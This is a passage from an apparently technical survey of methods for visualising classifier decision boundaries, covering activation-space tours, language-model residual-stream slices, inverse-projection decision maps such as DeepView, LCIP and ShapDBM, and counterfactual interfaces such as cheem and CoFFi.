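The clearest changes were in the VGG network's directions for cars and trucks, which were nearly parallel in the earliest layers and almost perpendicular by layer 18. At layer 30, trucks still tended to have positive values along the car direction. By layer 46, those values were negative, and the angle between the two groups exceeded 90°. Hoyt and Owen interpret this as the network pushing apart two classes that are hard to separate. Planes and ships stayed near zero along both directions.

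The network ended up confusing 19 of 1,000 test cars with trucks and 26 of 1,000 trucks with cars. It still had more trouble with cats and dogs, labelling 88 cats as dogs and 68 dogs as cats.

θ_k is the direction in which a class spreads most and has no necessary relation to a boundary normal. Two classes can look well separated along their class-specific directions even if the later layers distinguish them by something else. In the last hidden layer, w_i − w_j is the better choice for inspecting the boundary, while class-specific directions reveal variation that the boundary ignores.

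In the early layers of the ResNet-50, for example, the handbag images formed two groups, one with handles well above the bag and one with no strap or a strap close to it. The gap between the groups nearly closed by the final layers. Sandals also split into two groups in the middle layers, with flat and high-heeled sandals at the extremes. Keeping these differences did not help the network predict the training labels. A tour of the last layer can therefore miss structure that earlier layers represented, even if it shows every boundary.

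Hoyt and Owen also trained a simple linear classifier on the activations of each layer. On the VGG network, it reached 100% accuracy on training images by layer 18, while test accuracy rose until layer 30. A convolutional layer at the depth of layer 18 has about 16,000 units, more than the 10,000 images the classifier used, so it could have separated even random labels. Test accuracy is therefore the better measure of how far the classes had separated.

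### Curved boundaries and unreachable activations

In layers before the last hidden layer, at least one nonlinear step remains between the activations and the logits. For a ReLU network, the boundary in such a layer consists of flat pieces joined at creases, as in pixel space, so no single basis shows all of it edge-on. A program can build a view from the gradient of f_i − f_j with respect to the activations at a chosen input, but that view is exact only where the later layers keep the same linear form as at that input.

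*Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (Janik and Sankaran, 2022) describes a program that lets a user steer with such gradients. The program shows the learned features of GoogLeNet, an image network, on two principal components. The user turns an arrow to choose a direction v, and the program calculates the share of images in a class for which a small step along v would raise the class's score. It also shows images that lie along the arrow, so the user can guess what the direction represents.

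To respond quickly, the program stores projected gradients instead of full ones. Janik and Sankaran describe the result as an approximation. If g is a full gradient and v = Au lies in the plane of the screen, then g·v = (A'g)·u, so the projected gradient gives the same dot product as the full one if features and gradients use the same basis A. The larger limitation is that the arrow cannot point out of the plane, and the direction that matters most to a class may lie mainly outside it.

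Slices of activation space have a different problem. A program can place any point of a layer's activation space into the network and run the remaining layers, but many of these points correspond to no input. Consider a network with one input number x and two hidden units:

h_1 = max(0, x), h_2 = max(0, −x).

Every input produces a point on one of the two positive axes. The input x = 2 gives (2, 0) and x = −2 gives (0, 2). No input produces the point halfway between them, (1, 1), because x would have to be both positive and negative.

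If the logits are f_1 = h_1 and f_2 = h_2, the slice shows the boundary as the diagonal h_1 = h_2. The nearest point on it to (2, 0) is (1, 1), at a distance of 1.41. The only boundary point that an input can produce is (0, 0), at a distance of 2. So even in the last hidden layer, where a projection shows distances to the boundary correctly, the nearest boundary point may be one that no input can produce.

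A slice through activation space is more likely to include activations that no input can produce when the layer is wide. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers, so the activations it can produce in a first layer with 65,536 units form a set of at most 3,072 dimensions. A plane through three real activations typically meets that set only at those three points. A tour avoids this problem by drawing only the activations of actual inputs.

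To keep a slice within the set of activations that inputs can produce, a user can choose two directions in pixel space and compute how the activations change along them. In a ReLU network, the resulting plane stays within that set until an earlier unit switches on or off. As another safeguard, the user can shade each position by its distance from the nearest recorded activation, although some input may produce a position even if no image in the sample did.

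### Convolutions, branches and width

A convolutional layer is also linear, so Li, Zhao and Scheidegger's alignment works for it. They wrote out each convolution as a full matrix. Between two layers of 65,536 units each, that matrix would have 4.3 billion entries, nearly all of them zero. They note that there are faster ways to find a convolution's singular values. Max pooling is harder to align because it is neither linear nor a function of each activation separately.

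Their method also assumes that each layer receives its input only from the previous layer, but many networks have branches that split and rejoin, or connections that skip layers. A tour can display each branch separately, but Li, Zhao and Scheidegger leave showing the branches together to future research.

Li and Scheidegger (2021), in *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour*, align layers using the data instead of the weights. They pass the same n images through both layers, giving tables X and Y with one row per image. If the tables have the same number of columns, the program finds the rotation Q that minimises the total squared distance between the rows of XQ and the matching rows of Y. This rotation is Q = UV', where U and V come from the singular value decomposition X'Y = UΣV'. The method works for any two layers, including layers of different networks, because it uses only their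 activations on the same images.

The computation grows with the cube of the number of columns, and the largest layers have hundreds of thousands of units. Li and Scheidegger therefore average neighbouring activations and then reduce each layer to 15 dimensions with UMAP. They chose a nonlinear method because principal components may need many dimensions to cover the variation in a wide layer, and graphics hardware limits how many dimensions a browser can rotate smoothly. Since the 15 new axes have no individual meaning, users drag groups of points instead of handles.

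With 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the tour showed that GoogLeNet kept pictures of fish held by people separate from pictures of other fish until just before its final layer. GoogLeNet also clustered electronics, buildings and clothing together, while ResNet-50 spread them out more. The tour shows how the networks arrange images, but it cannot show the decision boundary exactly, even for the last hidden layer, because after UMAP a straight line on the screen no longer corresponds to a flat surface in the activations.

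### What a language model decides

A language model takes a text as input and computes a logit for every token (a word or part of one) in its vocabulary. A decision, in the simplest sense, is the choice of the next token. Each token is a class, and the boundary between two tokens is where their logits tie for highest.

Two papers use "boundary" in other senses, and neither tours or slices a model's activations. *Decision Potential Surface* defines the boundary for whole answers, as the set of prompts for which the two most probable output sequences are equally probable. A model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and answers of up to 32,768 tokens has roughly 10^170,000 possible answers, so the method samples a limited number for each prompt and compares the two most probable in the sample. *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a model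 labelled points as text and maps the labels it assigns to new points, which formed irregular regions for Llama-3-8b.

The view from the last hidden layer also applies to next-token prediction, except that the decision boundary is flat after the last hidden state is normalised. A transformer, the usual architecture of language models, keeps a list of numbers at each position in the text, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the final step as softmax(W_U·LN(h)), where h is the last state of the residual stream, LN is the normalisation, and W_U is the matrix of output weights.

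Whether it is also flat in h itself depends on the normalisation. A common version, RMSNorm, divides h by its root mean square r and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. With G as the diagonal matrix of these constants and no constants added to the logits, the gap between two tokens is

f_i − f_j = (w_i − w_j)·Gh/r.

Since r is positive, the tie occurs where (w_i − w_j)·Gh = 0, a flat surface through the origin. But doubling h doubles r and leaves the logits unchanged, so distance from this surface does not measure the logit gap. Normalising the states before projecting them solves this. Versions that also add a learned shift usually make the boundary curved in h.

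A comparison of three candidate tokens still fits on a two-dimensional screen, but the reduction to K − 1 dimensions no longer helps with the full vocabulary. OLMo-7B, an open language model, has 50,304 tokens and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so the differences between its tokens' output weights can span all 4,096 dimensions.

Some measurements suggest that a tour could use far fewer dimensions. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) examined 18 models and found that the region of the residual stream closest to the output had fewer than 20 effective dimensions on constrained prompts. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) estimated that the states of six small models occupy only 1% to 3% of the available dimensions, or about 8 to 23 in a 768-dimensional stream. This makes a tour more practical, but it also means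 that an arbitrary slice soon leaves the states that real text produces.

Very little published work combines tours or steerable slices with language models. *LayerFlow* (2025) links projections of a model's layers and displays their uncertainty, but it is not a tour. No grand tour of a large language model's activations seems to have appeared by late 2026.

The closest equivalent to the slices of image networks is a set of fixed pictures in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024). They took the activations A, B and C that three prompts produce after the first layer, at the last position in the text, and drew the plane through them, as Somepalli and colleagues did with photographs. For each point X on the plane, they replaced the original activation with X, ran the remaining layers, and measured the distance from the final state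 to those for A, B and C. The three distances set the amounts of red, green and blue at that point.

For OLMo-7B with random weights, the colours blended smoothly. As training progressed to 2,750 billion tokens, areas of solid colour appeared, and the transitions between them became sharper. The outputs of larger models also tended to change more abruptly along straight lines between unrelated prompts. Janiak and colleagues saw similar behaviour in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

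They also compared these areas with the much smaller regions in which no unit switches. On a line between two dissimilar prompts, the output of a half-billion-parameter Qwen2 model typically jumped sharply once, while hundreds or thousands of units switched. Most switches therefore had little effect on the output.

The colours show changes in the final state, which may not change the most probable token, so the coloured areas are not strictly decision regions. In three examples, however, the logit gap between the two prompts' top tokens followed a similar curve, so the sharp transitions probably often coincide with a change of prediction.

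Each position also combines three runs, because the distances to A, B and C each use the earlier text of their own prompt. If the prompts differ before their last token, the picture mixes three functions of X. Keeping one prompt's earlier text and colouring each position by the token with the highest logit would give an exact slice of the next-token boundary and need only one run per position.

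## Decision maps from nonlinear projections

A plane can pass through any three inputs but rarely through a fourth, and most of the plane lies far from the data. A decision map replaces the plane with a curved sheet that passes near thousands of inputs, and flattens the sheet onto the screen. Each pixel represents one point in the input space, and its colour shows the class the network predicts there.

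### From scatterplot to map

The map starts from a scatterplot of the data. The usual layout methods, t-SNE and UMAP, place similar inputs near each other by pulling neighbours together and pushing all points apart until the arrangement settles. Paiton and colleagues object that such layouts can put different points in the same place, distort distances and provide no way to map positions back to the original space.

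Decision maps supply the way back with an inverse projection, P⁻¹, which assigns a point of the original space to every position on the plot. Wang (2025), in *Enhanced Decision Maps for Exploring Classification Models*, describes the procedure:

1. Compute the position P(x) of every data point x on the plot.
2. Train a neural network to recover x from P(x), by making the distance between x and P⁻¹(P(x)) as small as possible.
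3. Lay a grid of pixels over the plot and compute P⁻¹(p) for each pixel p.
4. Run the classifier on each of these points, colour the pixel by the predicted class, and darken it where the classifier's confidence is low.

For MNIST, the third step generates a 784-pixel image for every pixel of the map. A map of 500 by 500 pixels therefore needs 250,000 generated images and the same number of forward passes. The colours are the classifier's real predictions for those images, but the images may differ a lot from the data.

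The pixel under a data point x shows the prediction for P⁻¹(P(x)), which is a reconstruction of x. For MNIST digits in a UMAP layout, Wang reports a mean squared error of 0.037. If this is an average over pixels scaled from 0 to 1, as its size suggests, a typical reconstruction lies √(784 × 0.037) ≈ 5.4 from the original digit. In Paiton and colleagues' tests, moving a digit by a distance of 2 or less could change an ordinarily trained network's prediction for 98% of MNIST digits. A map can therefore miss the boundary nearest to a digit even if the pixel under that digit has the right colour.

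### What the main variants change

In *Constructing and Visualizing High-Quality Classifier Decision Boundary Maps*, Rodrigues, Espadoto and colleagues (2019) start with a finished layout, usually from t-SNE or UMAP, and train a separate inverse projection for it. This suits users who have already chosen a layout. Oliveira and colleagues (2022) introduced supervised decision maps, which use one network for both the projection and its inverse and train it with class labels to separate the classes more clearly.

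DeepView, by Schulz and colleagues (2020), also uses the classifier to compute the layout. It runs UMAP with a distance that increases where the classifier's probabilities change, so inputs that the classifier treats differently land farther apart. Its sheet therefore changes with the classifier, while the sheets of the other two methods depend only on the data and any labels used in training.

Wang compared the three methods and found no overall winner. The supervised method took less than ten seconds on average to train. DeepView took more than 2.7 hours for a support vector machine with 5,000 points in 500 dimensions, and failed at resolutions above 150 by 150 pixels. But in DeepView's maps, pixels near a data point usually represented inputs close to that point. The other methods did this less reliably.

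When the sheet does not depend on the classifier, a user can compare several networks, or several checkpoints of one network, on the same layout. This avoids the movement that made t-SNE hard to follow over training. Wang compared networks this way on HAR, a dataset that uses 561 smartphone motion measurements to describe six activities. On the supervised map, a network with three hidden layers of 200 units had simpler borders than networks with four layers of 1,024 or 2,048 units. Wang suggests that larger networks have more chance to overfit. The maps show that the classifiers differ on this sheet, but measuring overfitting requires comparing training and test errors.

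The differentiable maps of Machado and colleagues (2024) add information to the class colours. Wang describes two views. One shows how far each pixel's point lies from the nearest decision boundary, which can reveal where a small change would alter the prediction. The other shows how far the point lies from the nearest training example, which can reveal where the classifier is extrapolating. The boundary view takes a lot of computation because it requires a search, such as an adversarial attack, at every pixel.

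### One sheet through a larger space

To see which part of the space a map covers, Wang generated six clusters of points in three dimensions, one for each class. After building the maps, Wang plotted the points P⁻¹(p) for all pixels back in the original space. The classifier divided that space into solid regions, but each of the three methods covered only a surface running near the clusters. The borders on a map were the curves where this surface crossed the decision boundary. If the surface did not reach the boundary between two classes, the map showed no border between them.

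Wang and Telea (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, investigated whether this was a general problem and concluded that the intrinsic dimension of inverse projections is always two. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a set of points varies locally, which can be much smaller than the number of coordinates.

Wang's thesis extends the work to six kinds of classifier and six ways of making a map, with three measurements of iris flowers as input. A decision tree assigned two separate regions to one species, but none of the maps showed both. Logistic regression has a flat boundary, but on DeepView's map the boundary looked complicated and the regions sometimes seemed disconnected. DeepView's sheet was crumpled, so it could cross the same boundary several times.

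In higher dimensions, Wang estimated the intrinsic dimension around each point from its 120 nearest neighbours. The program computed the principal components of these neighbours and counted how many accounted for at least 1% of the variance. It then averaged the counts over all points. Each dataset had 5,000 points, and three of them consisted of synthetic clusters that spread equally in all directions:

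| Points measured | Clusters, 10 dimensions | Clusters, 30 dimensions | Clusters, 100 dimensions | HAR | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 10.0 | 29.0 | 39.6 | 24.6 | 20.0 |
| Reconstructions, Rodrigues and colleagues' method | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| Reconstructions, supervised map | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Reconstructions, DeepView | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 8.3 | 7.6 |

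The estimate of 39.6 for the 100-dimensional clusters is far too low. Wang attributes this to the difficulty of estimating high dimensions, but the threshold alone could explain much of it. Each of 100 equal directions accounts for 1% of the variance on average, so random variation puts many of them just below the threshold.

Wang also applied the estimate to the points generated for all 250,000 pixels of each map. The result was 2 almost everywhere for the first two methods and about 2.5 on average for DeepView. Such values are expected because the 120 nearest pixels typically form a patch only about 12 pixels across, and any smooth surface looks flat at that scale. Wang points out that a continuous function can in principle map a plane onto a higher-dimensional space, as space-filling curves map a line onto a square, but a differentiable function can't.

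The table is more informative, because 120 of the 5,000 data points cover a much larger part of the map. Even over that area, the reconstructions varied in far fewer directions than the data. DeepView's values are higher because its sheet bends more to reach the data points. *Investigating desirable properties of inverse projections* found that smoother sheets approximate the data less well. Wang still recommends them, because a crumpled sheet can make a simple boundary look complicated.

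### Why distances on the map mislead

The scale of a decision map changes from place to place, whereas on a flat slice with equal axes, a centimetre on the screen represents the same distance everywhere. Suppose the nearest border on the map is ten pixels away. The matching point on the boundary is at most 0.5 away in input space if neighbouring pixels stand for inputs 0.05 apart, but it may be as much as 5 away if they stand for inputs 0.5 apart.

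Both figures are upper limits on the distance from the generated input to the boundary. The boundary may be much closer in a direction that leaves the sheet, which the map's class colours cannot show. A pixel deep inside a coloured region may therefore represent an input that a tiny change would reclassify.

Wang found such regions by measuring the true distance to the boundary for every pixel. On maps made with Rodrigues and colleagues' method for HAR, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, some regions had small distances even in the middle. Measuring the distance to the nearest training example showed a separate problem. On the supervised map of Fashion-MNIST, a cluster of data points covered an area whose pixels represented inputs far from the data.

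A gradient map colours each pixel by how fast P⁻¹ changes there. It shows where the scale is stretched, which helps users compare distances along the sheet.

### Ninety-six pairs of trousers

The shape of the sheet also depends on the layout, and t-SNE and UMAP can make groups look more separate than they are. Viewers can check for this with *dtour*, the steerable tour program described earlier, which moves smoothly between different layouts of the same data. Only the computed layouts can be interpreted, while the frames between them help the viewer follow the points.

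In one example, 70,000 Fashion-MNIST images move through a series of layouts with increasing repulsion between points. UMAP lies in the middle of the series and t-SNE near the end. In the UMAP-like layout, a tight group of 96 images sits among the shirts, dresses and pullovers, far from most trousers. When the user selects the group and moves back to a layout with less repulsion, it disperses, so its tightness is an artefact of repulsion. Its position among the tops still has a basis in the images, because all 96 show short trousers, whose compact outline resembles that of a top.

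Bags that looked like boots, by contrast, lay between the other bags and the footwear in every layout, which suggests that their position reflects a real similarity.

This example concerns the arrangement of the data, not a classifier's boundary, but the arrangement affects any decision map built on it. An inverse projection trained on the UMAP-like layout could generate images of trousers where the 96 images lie and images of tops around them, and the map would then show an island. With a different amount of repulsion, the island might break up even though the classifier had not changed. A user can check an island by changing the layout's settings and rebuilding the map.

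Another check is to compare the layout with linear projections. For 276,000 cells from developing mouse brains, UMAP split the choroid plexus cells into two distant groups. A tour through pairs of the first eight principal components showed them as one group throughout, and the *dtour* paper concludes that UMAP caused the split. The tour makes this likely, but every linear projection it shows could hide a gap that exists in the full eight dimensions.

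### Maps fast enough to redraw

Someone who changes a classifier and wants to see the effect at once needs a new map within moments. Wang says that most methods take about ten seconds for 250 by 250 pixels on an ordinary computer. A technique called binary split reduces the time by running the inverse projection and classifier on only some of the pixels:

1. Divide the map into blocks, for example 32 by 32 of them, and classify the centre of each.
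2. If a block has the same class as its neighbours above, below, left and right, colour the whole block.
3. Otherwise, divide it into four smaller blocks and repeat, down to single pixels if necessary.

Most of the computation then happens near borders. In a test on MNIST at 256 by 256 pixels, at most eight of the 65,536 pixels differed from the full map. At high resolutions, the method was more than ten times as fast as computing every pixel.

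Like the refined grids for planar slices, the technique can miss small islands. On a map 2,000 pixels wide, each of the 32 initial blocks in a row is 62.5 pixels across. The technique also does not speed up the training of the layout or the inverse projection. If only the classifier changes, Rodrigues and colleagues' method and the supervised method can reuse both, but DeepView has to build a new layout.

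### LCIP and a sheet that moves

Computing a decision map faster does not change which sheet through the data space it shows. *LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) lets the user pull that sheet towards a chosen data point. Its method, loss-controlled inverse projection, works with any layout and recovers some of the information that the layout discarded.

It uses three neural networks. An encoder turns each input x into a code z of 16 numbers. A decoder, which serves as the inverse projection, reconstructs x from its position y on the map and its code z. A third network tries to predict y from z, and the encoder learns to make this prediction fail, so that z mostly contains information that the position lacks. The encoder and decoder minimise

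J = L_rec − λ·L_adv,

where L_rec is the reconstruction error, L_adv is the third network's error, and λ sets the balance between them. For a pixel with no data point, the program interpolates a code z_p from the codes of the data points.

To move the sheet, the user selects a position p_s on the map, called the source, and a data point x_t, called the target. With Dec for the decoder and Enc for the encoder, the new inverse projection is

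P⁻¹(p) = Dec(p, z_p + α·K(p)·Δz),

where Δz = Enc(x_t) − z_(p_s) and K(p) = exp(−|p − p_s|²/(2σ²)).

The slider α controls how far the sheet moves, and σ controls how much of the map moves with it. With α = 1, the code at the source becomes the target's code. A pixel at distance σ from the source receives 61% of the shift, and a pixel at distance 3σ receives about 1%. Negative values of α move the sheet in the opposite direction.

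Since the position on the map stays the same, a distant source does not turn into the target. In one example, the source was a cat looking ahead and the target a tiger looking up. As α increased, the cat looked up but remained a cat.

Wang and colleagues tested how well the position and the code z were separated. On MNIST with a t-SNE layout, a network predicting the position from z explained about 1% of the variance, compared with 89% when they trained without the third network. The separation was weaker for Fashion-MNIST with UMAP, where z explained 20%. Without user control, reconstruction errors on test data were similar to those of three earlier inverse projections, and the generated inputs changed more smoothly from pixel to pixel.

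They also measured the intrinsic dimension by counting the components that each accounted for at least 5% of the variance. It was about 2 for a fixed sheet and about 3 when they combined the sheets produced as α went from 0 to 0.2, as expected from adding one slider. More targets could add other dimensions, but the decoder takes only 18 numbers as input, two for the position and 16 for the code, so the sheet can never sweep through more than 18 dimensions. That is slightly fewer than Wang's estimate for the MNIST data and far fewer than the 784 dimensions of its pixel space.

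The decision maps in *LCIP* come from a synthetic dataset with six classes in three dimensions. Wang and colleagues moved the sheet towards a target with α = 0.9 and away from it with α = −0.8, and the map changed as the sheet entered parts of the space it had not covered. This demonstrates the mechanism, but a single slider can sweep much of a three-dimensional space, while it covers a far smaller share of an image classifier's input space.

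Fifteen people tried the method on animal photographs. All of them could transfer an expression from one dog to another, but they generally failed to transfer it from a dog to a cat. They found the α slider fairly intuitive and the σ slider less so. These tasks tested image editing, and nobody had to find or interpret a decision boundary.

The code's effect depends on what the layout has discarded, so it is hard to predict. On MNIST with t-SNE, the code mostly changed the style of a digit. Wang and colleagues also note that steering is less intuitive for data that people cannot easily look at, such as audio or abstract features.

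Using LCIP to study adversarial perturbations would be harder still. A perturbation of length 0.25 is much smaller than typical reconstruction errors, and a code of 16 numbers probably does not preserve it. If the user chose an adversarial image as the target, the decoder would most likely generate an image close to the unaltered one. The sheet can move, but nothing guides it towards the nearest part of the boundary.

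### Maps built from Shapley values

In *ShapDBM*, Watkin, Archambault and Telea (2026) leave the sheet fixed and change the layout that shapes it. They arrange inputs by how each feature contributed to the classifier's output, so two images can be close together even if their pixels are very different.

The contribution of a feature is its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. Let v(S) be the classifier's output when only the features in a set S are present. The Shapley value of feature k among n features is

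φ_k = Σ_S [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n!]·[v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain k, and |S| is the number of features in S. This is the average change in the output when k joins the features already present, over all orders in which they could join.

Suppose a classifier has two features. Its output is 0.1 with neither, 0.5 with the first alone, 0.3 with the second alone, and 0.9 with both. The first feature adds 0.4 when added first and 0.6 when added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The second adds 0.2 or 0.4, so its value is 0.3. The two values sum to 0.8, the full increase from 0.1 to 0.9.

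For 784 pixels, the sum for each feature would have more than 10^235 terms, so Watkin and colleagues use an approximation for neural networks. They apply t-SNE to the resulting values instead of the pixels. The inverse projection still generates images because the classifier needs an image as input.

They tested the maps on MNIST, on SVHN (almost 100,000 colour photographs of house-number digits) and on four classes from CIFAR-10. Map accuracy is the share of images that land on a pixel coloured with the class the network predicts for them:

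| Dataset | Classifier accuracy | Map accuracy, layout from pixels | Map accuracy, layout from Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| SVHN | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-10, four classes | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

In *ShapDBM*, Shapley values greatly improved map accuracy on SVHN but slightly reduced it on the other two datasets. Watkin and colleagues suspect that the pixel layout groups house numbers partly by colour, which matters little to the classifier. In early tests on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, map accuracy was below 20%. The paper's text gives 95.8% instead of 96.8% for the pixel layout on MNIST, which does not change the comparison.

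The map for SVHN looks much less fragmented, but part of this improvement follows from the design. Shapley values are computed from the classifier's output, so images with the same prediction tend to be placed close together. The inverse projection then only has to generate an input that the classifier assigns to that class. The map can therefore have large, tidy regions even if the classifier's regions in pixel space are complicated.

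The generated images were also poor. Those for SVHN had muted colours, though their structure was better than with the pixel layout, and those for CIFAR-10 did not resemble the originals. Predictions for blurred images do not show where the boundary lies near real photographs, although Watkin and colleagues argue that the poor images are not a problem because inputs farther from the data reveal more about the classifier. Even with Shapley values, more than half of the CIFAR-10 images landed on the wrong colour.

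The SVHN map did suggest a way to improve the classifier. The digit 3 had three separate regions, for light, grey and dark digits, and the digit 7 was also split by brightness. Watkin and colleagues applied an edge-extracting filter to the images of these two digits, and accuracy rose by 1.3%. In an earlier study by Rauber and colleagues, filtering all the digits had raised it by 0.65%. However, filtering only certain digits requires knowing the images' labels. If Watkin and colleagues also used labels to choose which test images to filter, the filtering would have given the classifier information about the correct answer, which could account for some of the gain.

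Computing the map for SVHN took about 21 hours, mostly because of the Shapley values. Using a subset of 10,000 images took about three hours and gave a map accuracy of 86.2%, so much of the 21 hours may be unnecessary. The Shapley values depend on the classifier, so a user who retrains it has to compute them again and can't redraw the map interactively.

### Curved sheets and flat slices

A decision map and a planar slice both show predictions on a two-dimensional surface and omit everything off it. They differ in which inputs the surface approaches and in how easily a user can interpret shapes on it:

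| | Decision map | Plane through a chosen input |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs it shows | Approximate versions of many inputs | One to three inputs exactly |
| Distance on the screen | The scale changes from place to place | The same everywhere if the axes match |
| A flat boundary | Can look curved or broken | Looks straight |
| Inputs far from the data | Mostly between clusters and at the edges | Most of the plane |
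| Cost of 200 by 200 pixels | 40,000 generated inputs and 40,000 forward passes, after training P and P⁻¹ | 40,000 forward passes, plus any search for directions |

The plane is better for inspecting the boundary near a particular input because it contains that input and has a known scale. A decision map is better for an overview, for example to find a group of similar inputs that the network classifies unexpectedly. If the user then wants to inspect one of them more closely, the program should draw the plane through the original input rather than its reconstruction, which may lie on the other side of the boundary.

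A linear projection that takes the classifier into account could be a compromise. In *Interpretable Visualizations of Data Spaces for Classification Problems*, Jorgensen, Lin and colleagues (2025) choose a projection that balances the error in reconstructing the data against the error in reproducing the classifier's scores. If all the weight is on the reconstruction error, the result is a principal component plot.

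They tried this on a dataset of molecules labelled toxic or non-toxic to the nervous system. Principal components, t-SNE and UMAP hardly separated the two classes. Giving more weight to the classifier's scores made the separation clearer. With two classes and a linear classifier, a small weight on reconstruction lets one axis capture nearly the whole decision while the other shows variation among the molecules. With more classes or a curved boundary, points from opposite sides can again overlap.

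## Interfaces built around one prediction, and tests with users

A user often starts from a single prediction that looks wrong and wants to know what would have changed it. Three systems build the view around such a case. The first uses an estimate of which variables mattered to choose a projection, the second takes a planar slice through the case, and the third generates similar images.

### cheem: an explanation as a starting view

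*Exploring Local Explanations of Nonlinear Models Using Animated Linear Projections* (Spyrison, Cook and Biecek, 2022) describes the R package cheem. The package starts from a local attribution, a list of estimates of how much each variable contributed to one prediction. It uses Shapley values, the same averages that ShapDBM uses to lay out its maps.

cheem scales the chosen case's vector of Shapley values, φ, to unit length to get a direction a = φ/|φ|, and places every observation x at position a·x on a line. The screen shows one density curve per class along this line. A dashed line marks the chosen case, and a dotted line marks a comparison case, usually one with similar measurements that the model classified correctly.

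The user then picks a variable and rotates it into or out of the view, as in a manual tour, while the other coefficients adjust to keep the length of *a* at 1. If the classes merge when a variable leaves the view, that variable matters for the separation seen in that view.

In one example, Spyrison and colleagues trained a random forest on 333 penguins and chose penguin 243, a Gentoo that the forest misclassified as a Chinstrap. The Shapley values gave most of the weight to bill length and bill depth. But in the starting projection the bird looked like an ordinary Gentoo, so the attribution did not explain the error.

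They rotated the two bill measurements first and learned nothing. When they increased the contribution of flipper length, the penguin moved to a position more typical of Chinstraps. A plain scatterplot of flipper length against bill length then showed that the penguin's flippers were unusually short for a Gentoo and that it lay nearer the Chinstraps.

This explanation is plausible, but rotating the projection doesn't test it, because the forest is never run on a new input. The scatterplot shows that the bird is unusual, but not that this caused the misclassification. A direct test would be to increase the bird's flipper length in the data, keep its other measurements the same, and run the forest again, which condvis2 makes easy.

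The starting direction can also be a poor one for seeing the boundary. For a linear score with weights β_k, if absent variables take their average values m_k, the Shapley value of variable k is

φ_k = β_k(x_k − m_k).

The direction of the Shapley values depends on how far the case is from average on each variable, while the boundary normal depends only on the weights. Suppose two variables both have weight 1, and the case is 2 above average on the first and 1 below on the second. The Shapley values are then 2 and −1, and their direction is at an angle of 72° to the normal. If the data are Gaussian and the boundary passes through the centre, the best cut along that direction would leave 40% of the points on the wrong side, even though the boundary is flat.

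Rotation can mislead when the chosen case has high values on two variables. In a model of footballers' wages, Spyrison and colleagues found that Lionel Messi stayed at the high end when they rotated out either his offensive skills or his reactions, because the other variable took its place. Some such replacement must happen because the vector *a* has unit length, so the result shows that Messi scores highly on both variables but not how the forest combines them.

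All four examples in the paper use random forests with up to ten variables. For 5,000 footballers and nine variables, fitting the forest took 2.5 seconds and computing the Shapley values took 270 seconds. The Shapley values therefore have to be computed before the user starts, but the rotation itself is quick. The method can accept attributions from a neural network, but with hundreds of pixels, tiny handles would be a problem, as in any other manual tour.

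### A plane through the case and its neighbours

Sohns, Garth and Leitte (2023), in *Decision Boundary Visualization for Counterfactual Reasoning*, do run the model on new inputs. A counterfactual is an input similar to the chosen case for which the model predicts something else. Their program, CoFFi, displays an exact slice through the case so that the user can look for counterfactuals on it. It chooses the plane as follows:

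1. Standardise the variables, so that distances count them all on a comparable scale.
2. Find the nearest neighbours of the case, by default 50 with the same predicted class and 50 with a different one.
3. Compute the first two principal components of these 100 neighbours.
4. Draw the plane through the case along those two directions, and run the model at every pixel.

Principal components mainly capture changes that are common in the data. If two measurements usually rise together, they tend to rise together on the plane, whereas condvis2 would vary one and hold the other fixed.

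The plane preserves Euclidean distance in standardised units, and both screen axes have the same scale. Unlike on a decision map, the distance shown between the case and a visible border is therefore true to scale. CoFFi also draws the neighbours as circles, but it projects them onto the plane, so they may look closer to the case than they are. A circle whose colour differs from its background often belongs to a neighbour far from the plane.

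Sohns and colleagues define the boundary of a class as the points where its probability is 0.5. This is the same as a tie only when there are two classes, since with more classes a class can be the most probable with a probability of 0.4. The map colours each pixel by the most probable class, so a change of colour marks the decision boundary in the usual sense.

To find a counterfactual, the user hovers over or clicks a position beyond a border. A panel beside the map shows each variable's value there next to its value for the original case, and what the model would predict if only that variable changed. The user can also hold constant variables that nobody could change, such as age, and the program recomputes the plane without them.

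The main example is a random forest trained to diagnose diabetes from eight measurements of 768 women, with 80% accuracy in cross-validation. The forest predicted that one diabetic woman was healthy. Raising her body mass index by one unit changed the prediction to diabetes, but raising it by three units changed it back to healthy. On the slice, the one-unit increase led into a small island of the diabetes class. An automatic search for the nearest counterfactual could easily have returned a point on that island, without showing that a slightly larger increase would return the prediction to healthy.

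Sohns and colleagues then fixed her age, number of pregnancies, skin thickness and family history. On the new plane, the main diabetes region began at a glucose level above 155 or a body mass index above 47. After they also fixed insulin, they found a position where changes to the three remaining variables each lowered the predicted risk on their own but together switched the prediction to diabetes. Separate plots for each variable would not have shown this. These results describe the forest's output and give no medical reason to expect the same effect in a patient.

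A second example uses a small neural network for tabular data, with three hidden layers of 100 units. It predicts the position of a space shuttle radiator from nine sensor readings, with 99% accuracy. For one case, the slice showed that changing several sensor readings at once could change the predicted position, which the plots of single sensors had not revealed.

### How close is the boundary on that plane?

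Balancing the neighbours between classes is meant to turn the plane towards a nearby boundary, but it can fail. Suppose the centres of the two groups of neighbours are 2 apart, and each group has a variance of 1 along the line between them. The balanced sample then has a variance of 1 + 2²/4 = 2 along that line. If two directions perpendicular to the line each have a variance of 2.25, the first two principal components follow those directions instead. A flat boundary halfway between the groups would then be parallel to the plane and would not appear on it.

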